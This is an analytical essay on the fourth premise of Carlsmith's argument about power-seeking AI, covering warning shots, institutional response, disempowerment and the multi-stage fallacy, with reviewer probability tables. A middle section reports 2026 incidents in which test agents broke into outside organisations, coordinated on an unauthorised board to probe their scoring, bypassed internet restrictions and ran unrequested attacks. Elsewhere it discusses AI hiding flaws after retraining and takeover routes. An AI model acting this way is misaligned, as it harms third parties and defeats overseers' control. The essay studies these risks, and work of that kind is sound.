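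The values of *q* and *f* could also change as systems improve. A capable planner can look for opportunities instead of waiting for them. Hadshar describes a study by Pan and colleagues in which, when goals were badly specified, more capable agents departed further from the intended goals than weaker ones did, sometimes very suddenly. Better training could have the opposite effect, and there are already newer models than those tested in 2025.

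These experiments should change a forecaster's estimate for the third premise more than for the fourth. Someone who had expected ordinary training to remove coercive behaviour now has reason to think alignment is harder. But an estimate for the fourth premise already assumes that alignment is hard, so it already reflects much of what the tests reveal. To change that estimate by much, an experiment would have to show how far misaligned systems can get when competent people are trying to stop them.

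## Whether smaller failures would be corrected first

A system that tries to take power it shouldn't have will often fail, and people will then have a chance to prevent something worse. Many of the reviewers who gave the fourth premise a low probability disagree with many of those who gave it a high one about how well people would use that chance. Anonymous 1, at 10%, expects people to use it well. Soares, at 95%, expects them to squander almost any warning, and Kokotajlo doubts that useful warnings will come at all.

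Carlsmith expects warning shots because weak systems come before strong ones, and a weak system is easier to stop and worse at predicting that somebody will stop it. More of its attempts at misbehaviour should therefore fail. It might lie to its developers, break out of a test environment, or tamper with its reward signal. Researchers may also try to provoke such behaviour in settings they are confident they can control. Carlsmith would rather see these problems early, when the systems are easier to contain and there is more time to work out what went wrong.

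He finds it plausible that the failures would then become more serious, with systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure, and that people would still contain them. Each incident could also change the conditions the next system faces. Companies might recall products, legislatures might pass laws, and a frightening enough failure might lead to worldwide bans that nobody would have considered before.

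Correcting early failures can keep the damage below a trillion dollars only if somebody notices them and traces them to the systems' objectives, since a software bug or a malicious user calls for a different response. The fix also has to work on the more capable systems that come next. Enough developers, including those who would gain by ignoring the fix, have to adopt it before the losses grow too large.

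People also mean different things by "warning shot". Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, defines one by its effect on "a substantial fraction of the relevant human actors", such as governments and AI researchers. Carlsmith uses the term for the misbehaviour itself, whether or not anyone reacts. Two forecasters could expect the same incidents and still disagree about whether there will be warning shots, because one of them expects nobody to react.

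### How many chances people get

Suppose people notice 80% of serious incidents, correctly trace 70% of those to misalignment, and make a lasting fix or restriction in response to 30% of the ones they trace. Any one incident then has about a 17% chance of leading to lasting correction. If the incidents are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 60% after five incidents and 91% after thirteen. An estimate as low as Anonymous 1's therefore doesn't require much confidence in people's competence, provided there is a long series of failures that people survive.

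The weak point is the assumption that each incident gives an independent chance of correction. Suppose instead that there is a 30% chance that institutions can respond properly at all. If they can, every incident they trace leads to correction, and five incidents make correction almost certain. If they can't, more incidents won't help, so the overall chance of correction can't exceed 30%. Soares's view of institutions is close to this, since he expects the same weaknesses to show up every time.

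Governments do change, and a shocking incident can move people who were indifferent to a mild one, so the truth is probably somewhere in between. But each incident that passes without a lasting response should make a forecaster less hopeful, because it is more evidence that the next one will pass the same way.

### How correction could fail

Garfinkel argued in 2020 that if AI improves gradually, people should notice a serious problem well before it becomes catastrophic, and presumably wouldn't keep building systems that fail in the same horrible way. Carlsmith thinks relying on this is overoptimistic. More capable systems are better at predicting whether people will detect an attempt to gain power, so visible incidents could become rarer even if the systems' objectives are no better. He adds that a system may need much the same understanding to see the benefits of power as to see the drawbacks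 of getting caught. If so, the period of clumsy, obvious attempts could be very short or never happen, even if AI as a whole improves slowly.

This makes a quiet period hard to interpret. Suppose developers retrain a system after an incident, and they are equally likely to have fixed its objective or only taught it to hide the flaw. Suppose also that a fixed system has a 90% chance of causing no visible trouble in the following year. If a flawed system hides the flaw badly and has only a 10% chance of a quiet year, a quiet year raises the probability of a real fix from 50% to 90%. If it hides the flaw well and has an 80% chance of a quiet year, the probability rises only to 53%.

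Some systems might also behave well for years after release because taking power isn't yet worth the risk. Carlsmith suggests this could change if other misaligned systems had already thrown society into disorder. The worst failures would then happen when people were least able to deal with them.

People could also notice a failure but mistake its cause. Carlsmith warns that they might blame early failures on the AI's lack of intelligence, and Soares expects people to say this. They would then naturally build a more capable model, which would make things worse if the objectives were at fault.

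Understanding the cause of a failure may not be enough to get it corrected if the safer method costs more or makes the system less capable. AI researchers call this extra cost or lost capability an alignment tax, and it adds to the competitive pressure to skimp on safety. Carlsmith can imagine a point at which nearly every responsible developer knows that existing systems are prone to seek power, and other people use those systems anyway. He cites climate change as a precedent. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, senior officials began to pay attention in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, yet the problem was still getting worse when he wrote in 2021. He allows that harm from AI might be more immediate and easier to attribute.

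Fast progress would leave less time for any of this. Suppose misaligned AI has done $100 million of damage in total by the time people take the problem seriously. That total has to double about thirteen times to reach a trillion dollars. If it doubles every two years, people have more than 26 years to respond, but if it doubles every four months, they have less than four and a half years. Companies can recall a product quickly, as Garfinkel pointed out to Carlsmith, but governments can easily spend four years negotiating a treaty.

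### Pandemics and nuclear accidents

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares thinks few systems will be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so he doesn't expect many warnings that large. He also argues that people would waste such a warning if they got one. He calls Covid-19 a ten-trillion-dollar warning shot about pandemics, but bets that the world won't respond by stopping gain-of-function research or maintaining the capacity to produce vaccines quickly. In his view, gain-of-function research has very dubious benefits and only a handful of academics defending it. If civilisation can't ban that, he sees no reason to expect it to restrain AI, which has visible benefits and enormous business interests behind it.

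Carlsmith found the example "fairly compelling", but replied that the reactions to the much smaller disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island are instructive too. He writes in his report that nuclear accidents contributed to large cuts in the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States, and that nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have predicted in 1950.

Soares had also predicted that a warning probably wouldn't even slow AI research. Carlsmith answered with a scenario in which a rogue AI crashes the financial system and tries to kill everyone with a biological weapon, but kills 50 million people. The world regains control through extreme measures, such as turning off the entire internet and destroying many computers. He can readily imagine this leading to research bans, intense international coordination, and countries threatening to bomb one another's large computing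 clusters. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough. But he doesn't expect it to happen, because the system would have to be capable of killing 50 million people but not the rest.

So the two disagree more about whether people would survive an enormous disaster than about how they would react to it. The scenario also does little to lower the probability of the fourth premise, since the damage would pass a trillion dollars before anyone banned anything. People would have to react strongly to a much smaller disaster to keep the premise from coming true.

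Aschenbrenner thinks smaller failures might be corrected first. He imagines a frightening failure that people stop, followed by a moratorium during which narrower AI systems help solve alignment. Carlsmith replied that a worldwide moratorium on a profitable industry would be hard to achieve. He also doubted that many systems would be dangerous enough to frighten everyone into a moratorium and still fail to take over.

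Three Mile Island is the best of these precedents for the fourth premise. Chernobyl cost nearly a trillion dollars, so if the world waited for an AI accident that large before acting, the damage would already be close to the premise's threshold. Three Mile Island cost far less and still hardened American opinion against nuclear power. But nuclear power was easier to restrict than AI may be, because reactors are easy to find and have known owners, and electricity companies had other fuels to burn. France kept building reactors after both accidents, which did little to undermine American caution, whereas a single country that carried on with dangerous AI could make the fourth premise true by itself.

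Soares's example also has a weakness. Scientists still disagree about whether the coronavirus came from a laboratory. People may have failed to act because they couldn't agree that risky research caused the pandemic, rather than because they ignored a clear lesson. An AI company's records might show much faster what was to blame for a failure.

Soares's bets have mostly turned out as he expected. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, a partial step that falls far short of the conclusive worldwide end Soares asked about. Three months later, the US health department began to cancel about $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, which had been among the first vaccines available in the pandemic.

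### The breaches of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that agents under test had broken into the computers of real organisations. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible and moved to contain them.

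METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

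On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency (2026) attributes the breaches to misconfigured tests in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Reuters (2026) reports in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

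Carlsmith's report predicted that warnings roughly like these would come well before a catastrophe, with systems breaking out of contained environments and gaining access without permission. The breaches are also evidence against the idea that systems at this level will hide every sign of trouble until they are strong enough to win, since the agents in the July attack left tens of thousands of messages and files behind. But none of this contradicts Soares's claim about the narrow range of capability, because he was talking about far larger failures.

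The companies also did not find out especially quickly. Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents, and Anthropic's disclosure came at least about three months after its earliest test. A system trying to stay hidden could do a lot in that time.

No damage near the scale of the fourth premise followed. For comparison, Nvidia confirmed in September that it was buying all of Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, about 1.3% of a trillion dollars (The Next Web, 2026, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open*).

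It's also unclear whether the July attack was misaligned power-seeking in Carlsmith's sense. If the agents cared about the scoring more than the task, their objectives had gone wrong, and they gained access to computers nobody meant them to enter. The attack could count even though OpenAI was only testing them, because Carlsmith treats a system that escapes its test environment as deployed. But the agents were being tested on hacking, and METR's finding suggests narrow curiosity about the scorer more than an attempt to gain lasting influence. Anthropic's cases are even harder to classify, because a model in a misconfigured test may attack a real target while believing it has permission.

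Whether better barriers would correct the problem depends on where the main fault lay. They would if it lay in the test environments. If it lay in the agents' objectives, better barriers would contain the present models, but later models would still have the problem.

### How companies and governments responded

*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) says that OpenAI paused its deployment-focused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful actions) for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI said its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. It began releasing the model to selected customers two days later, 52 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, but gave only a small group of testers access to the full hacking abilities. *Improving our alignment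 and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Anthropic halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

In another failure soon afterwards, on 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got round a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, reported that OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI set no date for resuming and said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

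OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company did so because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The shelved release is good evidence for Carlsmith's view that developers have strong incentives to avoid costly failures, and for Anonymous 1's hope that they will act on small ones. OpenAI gave up a launch over problems that had cost a tiny fraction of a trillion dollars, so Soares's prediction that a warning would have almost no effect looks too strong. But most of the August measures lasted only weeks, and OpenAI released a more capable model soon after they ended. The September escape also shows that the company hadn't solved the underlying problem of keeping agents within their limits.

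Tests of Astra by Britain's AI Security Institute support the same conclusion. The Next Web (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that a pre-release version completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute tested Astra with OpenAI's hacking safeguards switched off, so customers might not see the same behaviour. Astra may also have been better at completing the attack without being more inclined to try it. In either case, the later system was more dangerous without its safeguards, so it is more important that they keep working.

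Rivalry affected what the companies were willing to promise. In February 2026, before the breaches, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry should coordinate on the speed of progress, and he committed Anthropic to taking in outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment. The two companies agreed to more scrutiny fairly easily, but a slowdown still depends on rivals who might not join, as one would expect from Carlsmith's argument about the alignment tax.

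Governments did less. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describes it as self-policing, and nobody can enforce it in court. The United States also announced a channel with China for communicating about AI incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which puts duties on developers of the most advanced models, takes effect in January 2027, but the state had settled on it before the July attack. The European Union, by contrast, postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 through an amendment that came into force on 27 July, according to The National Law Review (2026) in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

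So far, the public response looks more like Soares's account of the pandemic than like the reaction to Three Mile Island. But that response is less than three months old, and legislatures rarely act that fast. The companies' behaviour gives Anonymous 1 more support, but an answer as low as 10% is justified only if those restraints last for decades and also bind developers who have had no embarrassing incident of their own.

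## Whether a trillion dollars of damage marks a real stage

People can learn from a very costly AI disaster only if it happens while humans are still in charge. Carlsmith builds this possibility into his argument by giving the disaster its own premise, one step before disempowerment. He sees "a very big difference" between a trillion dollars of damage and the complete disempowerment of humanity, especially if AI improves slowly, but he thinks things would look dire by the time misaligned systems had done that much harm. Garfinkel doubts that the threshold is useful because the damage could take so many forms, and Soares doubts it because he thinks few systems would stop at that much damage.

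### What counts as damage

Garfinkel found the fourth and fifth premises hard to judge separately because he was unsure what damage to picture. His examples include a crash, a pandemic, a policy that slows growth, wrecked infrastructure, the collapse of a very valuable company, and a political conflict that an AI system stirs up. Some of these would require much more frightening misalignment than others.

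A policy is probably the least dramatic way for AI to cause a trillion dollars of damage. Suppose AI systems that advise governments favour rules that protect the systems' own position, and these rules lower world growth by a tenth of a percentage point every year. With world output at about $100 trillion, the loss is $100 billion in the first year and $200 billion in the second, and the total reaches a trillion after four years. Economists might never agree that the loss had happened. A pandemic would be far more visible. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so 100,000 deaths would reach the threshold.

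Other cases are hard to price. If a company worth a trillion dollars collapsed, its shareholders would lose that much, but its staff and buildings could go to other companies, so the world would lose less. It's also unclear whether to subtract the good the same systems do from the damage, since a misaligned system might waste a trillion dollars while adding five trillion to output.

A forecaster who pictures the growth-slowing policy might give the fourth premise 80% and the fifth 20%, since such damage is easy to do and far from a takeover. Another, who pictures attacks on power stations, might answer 25% and 64%. Both pairs of answers imply a 16% chance of disempowerment, even though the forecasters seem to disagree sharply about each premise.

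Garfinkel's remedy was to skip the fourth premise and estimate disempowerment directly. Carlsmith accepts that people who disagree about a single premise may be interpreting it differently, and he thinks the overall probability of disempowerment is less ambiguous. In an appendix to his report, he merges the last three premises into one step and gives it a probability of 20%, while multiplying his separate estimates for them gives about 25%. These figures aren't exactly comparable, because the shorter argument has no premise about incentives, but both versions put the overall risk at about 5%.

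Skipping the premise wouldn't remove all the ambiguity, though, because Garfinkel was also unsure what counts as disempowerment. He asked about the world of Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which computer emulations of human brains run the economy. Carlsmith tends to count the emulations as human. He called it an edge case if non-human systems took over through voluntary trade that most people wouldn't have wanted on reflection. Garfinkel also imagined an AI system that behaves like a benign dictator, caring about welfare and inequality but refusing to be shut down. Carlsmith was inclined to say this isn't the relevant kind of disempowerment if humans can still direct large amounts of resources as they wish.

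### Disempowerment without damage

Carlsmith conceded to Garfinkel that AI systems could conceivably "outgrow" human institutions without causing any damage. They might have their own thriving economy and expand into space much faster than humans. This seems to conflict with his remark to Soares that basically any story of catastrophe implies a trillion dollars of damage. He may think damage-free takeovers are possible but very unlikely. Or one could count the loss of humanity's future as damage, but then the fourth premise would come true only when the fifth did, so it wouldn't mark an earlier stage.

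Later work has taken this possibility more seriously. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a future in which human labour's share of income falls towards zero, but people stay well off through investments or government payments. Output grows quickly and the economy looks healthy by the usual measures, while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions, until almost all activity serves ends that have nothing to do with people. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise argue that permanent disempowerment need not begin with an acute disaster. They describe one path in which humanity fails to recover from a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and another in which people transfer authority to AI systems, gradually lose influence, and eventually have no realistic way to get it back.

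Much of this lies outside Carlsmith's argument, because power that people simply hand over doesn't count as misaligned power-seeking. But if flaws in their objectives also led the systems to lobby against any law that would limit their role, that would be misaligned power-seeking, and it might never cause a measurable loss.

Garfinkel asked whether disempowerment could happen piecemeal, with one set of systems removing a "unit" of human agency one year and another set removing a second unit the next. Carlsmith thinks it could, but he is more optimistic that people would notice a slow process and coordinate to stop it. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, Sienicki and Sienicki point out that these scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. In one scenario they discuss, people hand their decisions to AI systems and never challenge them. Sienicki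 and Sienicki also stress that delegation alone isn't disempowerment, because people may keep the right to overrule or replace the systems.

Still, a process that does no obvious damage gives people less to notice. They would also have to organise against something that was making many of them richer.

If takeovers can happen without damage, multiplying the probabilities for the fourth and fifth premises understates the chance of disempowerment. Suppose that 5% of the futures with less than a trillion dollars of damage end in disempowerment. That adds less than two percentage points to Carlsmith's 26%, but it raises Anonymous 1's 9% to 13.5%, because that reviewer sees a 90% chance that damage stays below a trillion dollars.

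A better dividing line might be the point at which people can no longer take back power from AI systems. Carlsmith discusses such a point but doesn't make it a premise. A system might have so many hidden copies that people could remove them all only by shutting down the internet, or it might control weapons that make fighting it too destructive. People might then agree to share power with it. Carlsmith thinks the situation would already be dire and might not stay stable, since a system with long-term goals would still have reason to seek more power. A system could reach this point before it had done much damage, while one that had wasted a trillion dollars of computing time might be quite easy to stop. But loss of control would be harder to observe than large financial losses, and people might realise it had happened only when they tried to intervene.

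### How many systems would stop at a trillion dollars

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares says he expects only a narrow range of capability between an AI that can do a trillion dollars of damage, or even ten trillion, and one that can kill everyone. He thinks a system's thinking can suddenly become much more useful even while its quality improves slowly. For example, he expects he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work from trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours from six-year-olds. Developers might spend a long time taking a system from the level of a rat to that of a monkey in some field, and then pass the dangerous threshold in a weekend.

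He also says that getting 90% of the way to understanding how to build nanomachines doesn't produce machines with 90% of the effect. Carlsmith wasn't sure about this, because early aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet and it took time to reach the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic. He found the comparison with six-year-olds more convincing, and thought it plausible that making a model ten times larger could greatly improve the quality of its thinking.

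The chance of a trillion-dollar failure depends heavily on how long the leading systems stay in the range. If such failures occur independently at an average rate of *r* a year while the systems are in the range, and the systems stay there for *t* years, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − e^(−*rt*). At an average of one failure every two years, the chance is 92% over five years, 39% over one year and about 0.3% over a weekend.

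This reasoning applies best to damage by a single system. The fourth premise counts the damage from all systems together, and thousands of fairly weak ones could reach a trillion dollars even if none of them could threaten humanity. Older systems may also stay in use after stronger ones appear. But such slow, scattered losses look least like a step towards a takeover, so they are weak evidence that the trillion-dollar threshold is a natural stage.

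Carlsmith was sympathetic to Soares's argument. He said he had been thinking about revising his probability for the fifth premise to reflect a stronger correlation between a trillion dollars of damage and full disempowerment. Such a revision could raise the overall chance of disempowerment or leave it unchanged. On his original numbers, there is a 39% chance of more than a trillion dollars of damage without complete disempowerment, given the first three premises. Suppose the narrow range between the two outcomes halves this to 19.5%. If the other 19.5 points go to takeovers, the fourth premise stays at 65%, the fifth rises from 40% to 70%, and the chance of disempowerment rises from 26% to 45.5%. If those points go to futures with less than a trillion dollars of damage, the fourth premise falls to 45.5%, the fifth rises to 57%, and the chance of disempowerment stays at 26%.

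Soares's argument alone doesn't show which of these is right. He argues that few disasters would do a trillion dollars of damage yet stop short of a takeover, but the likelihood of a takeover also depends on how often things would go badly wrong. Soares thinks they nearly always would, so he expects takeovers.

Carlsmith's account of disempowerment partly supports Soares. In his replies to Garfinkel, he puts the most weight on two kinds of scenario. In one, a group of AI systems gains an advantage so large that it can take nearly all the power. The first trillion dollars of damage might then be part of the takeover itself. In the other, misaligned systems all over the world gain power in different ways over a fairly short period, perhaps less than five years. Only the second clearly leaves people time to see the damage and respond.

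### The two premises together

Reviewers may draw the line between damage and disempowerment in different places, so the last column of the table gives the product of their answers to the fourth and fifth premises. This is the chance that both are true if the first three are. The superforecasters' figure is approximate because it is the product of two medians.

| Reviewer | Fourth premise | Fifth premise | Both |
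|---|---|---|---|
| Soares (off the cuff) | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| Lifland | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Wallace | 95% | 75% | 71% |
| Levinstein | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Nanda | 63% | 64% | 40% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 40% | 26% |
| Tarsney | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Garfinkel | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 13% |
| Anonymous 1 | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Superforecaster panel | 25% | 5% | 1% |
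| Anonymous 2 | over 80% | far below 1% | under 1% |
| Thorstad | 30% | 0.5% | 0.15% |

Aschenbrenner, Garfinkel and Anonymous 1 gave the fourth premise probabilities of 65%, 50% and 10%, but their probabilities for that premise and disempowerment together are 13%, 15% and 9%. The odds that Aschenbrenner and Anonymous 1 imply for the fourth premise differ by a factor of nearly 17, while the three combined probabilities all lie within a factor of two of each other. Part of the disagreement is therefore about which premise the same doubt should count against. Aschenbrenner and Anonymous 1 both expect people to correct misbehaving systems, but Aschenbrenner treats this as a reason to doubt disempowerment, while Anonymous 1 treats it mostly as a reason to doubt the trillion dollars of damage.

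Aschenbrenner and Anonymous 1 still disagree about the chance of a disaster that costs over a trillion dollars but leaves humans in control. Aschenbrenner's answers imply a 52% chance, and Anonymous 1's imply only 1%. A government deciding how much to spend on preparing for such disasters would need to know who is right, and it couldn't learn that from Garfinkel's direct estimate of disempowerment. The close match between Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner on the combined figure may also be partly luck, since Garfinkel was assuming more serious misalignment.

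Reviewers who give the fourth premise similar probabilities can also disagree widely about disempowerment. Nanda and Aschenbrenner differ by two percentage points on the fourth premise, but Nanda thinks disempowerment is about three times as likely as Aschenbrenner does, given the first three premises. Levinstein and Anonymous 2 disagree even more, giving the fourth and fifth premises together probabilities of 40% and less than 1%. Almost all of the difference within each pair comes from the fifth premise.

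Among the individual reviewers, excluding the superforecaster panel and Soares's quick guesses, the combined figures for the two premises are much more spread out than the answers to the fourth premise alone, at least when measured in odds. The highest and lowest answers to the fourth premise differ by a factor of 171, while Kokotajlo's and Thorstad's combined figures differ by a factor of about 3,900. The wider spread depends on Thorstad and Anonymous 2, who nearly rule out complete disempowerment. Without them, the combined figures differ by at most a factor of about 60, between Kokotajlo and Anonymous 1, while the factor for the fourth premise stays at 171. Merging the two premises brings the other reviewers somewhat closer together but leaves Thorstad and Anonymous 2 much further from them.

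## Whether multiplying premises pushed the estimates down

Merging the fourth and fifth premises changes which reviewers seem to agree. Soares thinks the number of premises also affects the size of the estimates. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he worries that Carlsmith's 5% is mostly the result of splitting the argument into six premises.

Critics call this error the multi-stage fallacy. People who want to look reasonable tend to give each step of an argument a probability near one half. If they do that for *n* steps, the product is about 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Splitting the same argument into ten steps would lower the result to 0.1% with no new evidence. Soares notes that Carlsmith's 5% lies between the figures for three and six steps, close to their geometric mean (4.4%).

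Soares illustrates the fallacy with a 2015 forecast by Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him an even chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. Soares argues that whatever carries a candidate through the early stages will probably help with the later ones too, so the later probabilities should have been much higher. His explanation is plausible, though one win doesn't prove that 2% was wrong.

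Carlsmith anticipated this problem in his report, writing that forecasters may struggle to imagine the earlier premises being true, that they may avoid very high probabilities, and that a catastrophe could happen even if some premise is false. Overlooking such catastrophes makes the overall estimate too low but doesn't affect the fourth premise, whose probability already assumes the first three. Struggling to imagine the earlier premises or avoiding very high probabilities could lower the estimate for the fourth premise itself.

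### Checks with fewer steps

Soares checked whether splitting the argument into more premises lowered his own estimate. For Carlsmith's shorter argument, he gave 85% to APS systems being feasible, 95% to alignment being much harder, and 95% to catastrophe following, which multiply to 77%. His quick guesses for the six premises were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He took the difference as a sign that he hadn't fully avoided the fallacy either.

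About half of the eight-point drop comes from rounding. In the short version, a single 95% covers everything from deployment to catastrophe. In the long version, he gave 95% to the fourth premise and 95% to the fifth, which multiply to about 90%. To stay at 95%, he would have needed about 97.5% for each, but he was guessing to the nearest five points. The rest comes from his lowering Alignment Difficulty from 95% to 90%. He was answering nearly the same question both times, because he thought strong incentives were certain.

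Carlsmith's own three-premise version uses probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 5%, as in his six-premise version. The geometric mean of his six original probabilities is 61%, so if he had kept the same average doubt per step, three steps would have given 23%. He gave the broader steps lower probabilities instead, so the number of steps alone doesn't determine his answer.

This is a weak test, though. Carlsmith says he had got used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent. Anyone who already has a total in mind can also choose three numbers that produce it. A better test would be to give half of a group of forecasters the short argument and the other half the long one. Open Philanthropy's form gave all the reviewers the same six premises, so their answers don't allow that comparison.

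Carlsmith also reversed the argument and estimated the probabilities of the ways things might go well. Soares didn't find this reassuring, because only one of the reasons for safety then has to hold. Someone with moderate doubt about each of six such reasons would still put the chance of safety at 63 in 64, or about 98%. He suggested that Carlsmith instead consider an argument in which survival requires all three of at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a competent research culture that takes alignment seriously. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which Soares offered only as an illustration, the chance of survival is 22.5%.

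Carlsmith found the example helpful, but replied that the result depends on whether people need all three to survive. If they are sure to survive with all three, and have a 30% chance when at least one is missing, their overall chance is about 46%. Soares's list can therefore make survival look too unlikely, just as Carlsmith's can make catastrophe look too unlikely.

### Arguments that really have many steps

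Carlsmith's main defence is that some claims do require many things to be true. One example is a prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. It is right to multiply probabilities here, and the tiny result is no sign of a fallacy. Carlsmith thinks the skill lies in choosing premises that match the argument's separate uncertainties. If one underlying fact makes several premises more likely, that fact should become a premise itself. For Trump's nomination, that fact might be that he was a very effective campaigner.

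He suggests some facts of this kind for AI, such as very fast progress, generally incompetent institutions, or Yudkowsky being right about most things. But he also points out that the technical difficulty of alignment has little to do with when APS systems arrive or how well institutions respond to them. Soares agreed that some arguments are conjunctive. He thinks the case for survival is one of them, and that Carlsmith's way of dividing the argument hides this.

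If Carlsmith is right about the technical side, assuming the third premise shouldn't raise the probability of the fourth very much, because the fourth is largely about how people respond. But besides its technical claim, the third premise requires that unsafe systems look attractive to deploy, which depends partly on customers, regulators and rivals. The same people and institutions will decide whether those systems do a trillion dollars of damage.

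Carlsmith also explains the gap between his estimate and Soares's more simply, by saying that he puts more weight on many separate reasons for hope, such as easier alignment, slower progress and more competent institutions. Soares gives a probability above 90% to many premises that Carlsmith thinks have a substantial chance of being false, and these differences add up. On this account, their estimates would still be far apart if the argument had fewer premises.

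Lifland thinks readers underestimate how many actors could each cause a disaster. He suggests asking instead which states of the world would make an AI catastrophe extremely unlikely from then on, and how likely people are to reach one. He compares these states to the "win conditions" that players often aim for in strategy board games, positions from which they would feel confident of winning.

Carlsmith objected that full success is too broad a target, because a forecaster would also have to consider people misusing well-aligned AI, merely mediocre futures, and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland replied that one can ask which states are stable enough to prevent an obvious catastrophe without asking whether they are ideal.

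That narrower question suits the fourth premise well. If the first three premises hold, avoiding a trillion dollars of damage requires reaching a state in which misaligned systems do little harm and staying there until 2070. Suppose there is a 70% chance of reaching such a state in time, and then a 2% chance each year, for 25 years, that it breaks down and great damage follows. The chance of avoiding the damage is 70% × 0.98²⁵, or about 42%, so the probability of the fourth premise is about 58%. A forecaster who thought only about reaching the safe state might have said 30%.

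This reasoning has its own bias, because each condition added as a requirement for safety makes safety look less likely. People might also repair an agreement before its breakdown did much harm, in which case 2% a year is too high.

Lifland still multiplied his answers to the six premises, which gave him 30%, and he predicted 35% to 40% for any existential catastrophe caused by AI. Part of the difference is for routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out, so he doesn't seem to think multiplying made his estimate far too low.

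### Assuming that alignment is hard

A forecaster who doesn't fully assume the third premise is true can give the fourth too low a probability. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI. The probabilities in the table are invented, and those for the fourth premise apply when the third is true.

| Kind of world | Chance | Third premise | Fourth premise, given the third | Third and fourth both true |
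|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 50% | 70% | 90% | 31.5% |
| Careful | 50% | 10% | 30% | 1.5% |

Someone who averages the two probabilities for the fourth premise gets 60%. But if the third premise is true, the world is probably a careless one. Careless worlds in which alignment is hard make up 35% of all cases, and careful ones make up 5%. The chance that the world is careless therefore rises from 50% to 35/40, or 87.5%, and the probability of the fourth premise is

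0.875 × 90% + 0.125 × 30% = 82.5%.

The forecaster who said 60% was right about each kind of world, but wrong to keep the odds between them at fifty-fifty after assuming the third premise, which is much more likely to be true in one than in the other. The third premise has an overall probability of 40%, so this mistake lowers the probability of both premises together from 33% to 24%.

The same problem would arise for anyone who multiplied the probabilities of the premises as Thorstad restates them, without Carlsmith's conditions. That would be correct only if the premises were independent.

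Carlsmith and Wallace both seem to have taken the earlier premises into account, but neither gives the estimate he would have made without them, so nobody can tell whether the adjustment was large enough.

The fourth premise can also become less likely when we assume the third. If alignment is obviously hard, people might take more care than if it looked nearly solved. Suppose the danger is obvious in half of all worlds. In those worlds, the third premise has a 70% chance of being true, but the fourth has only a 40% chance because people are frightened. In the other half, the chances are 10% and 80%. The simple average for the fourth premise is again 60%, but it falls to 45% if we assume the third.

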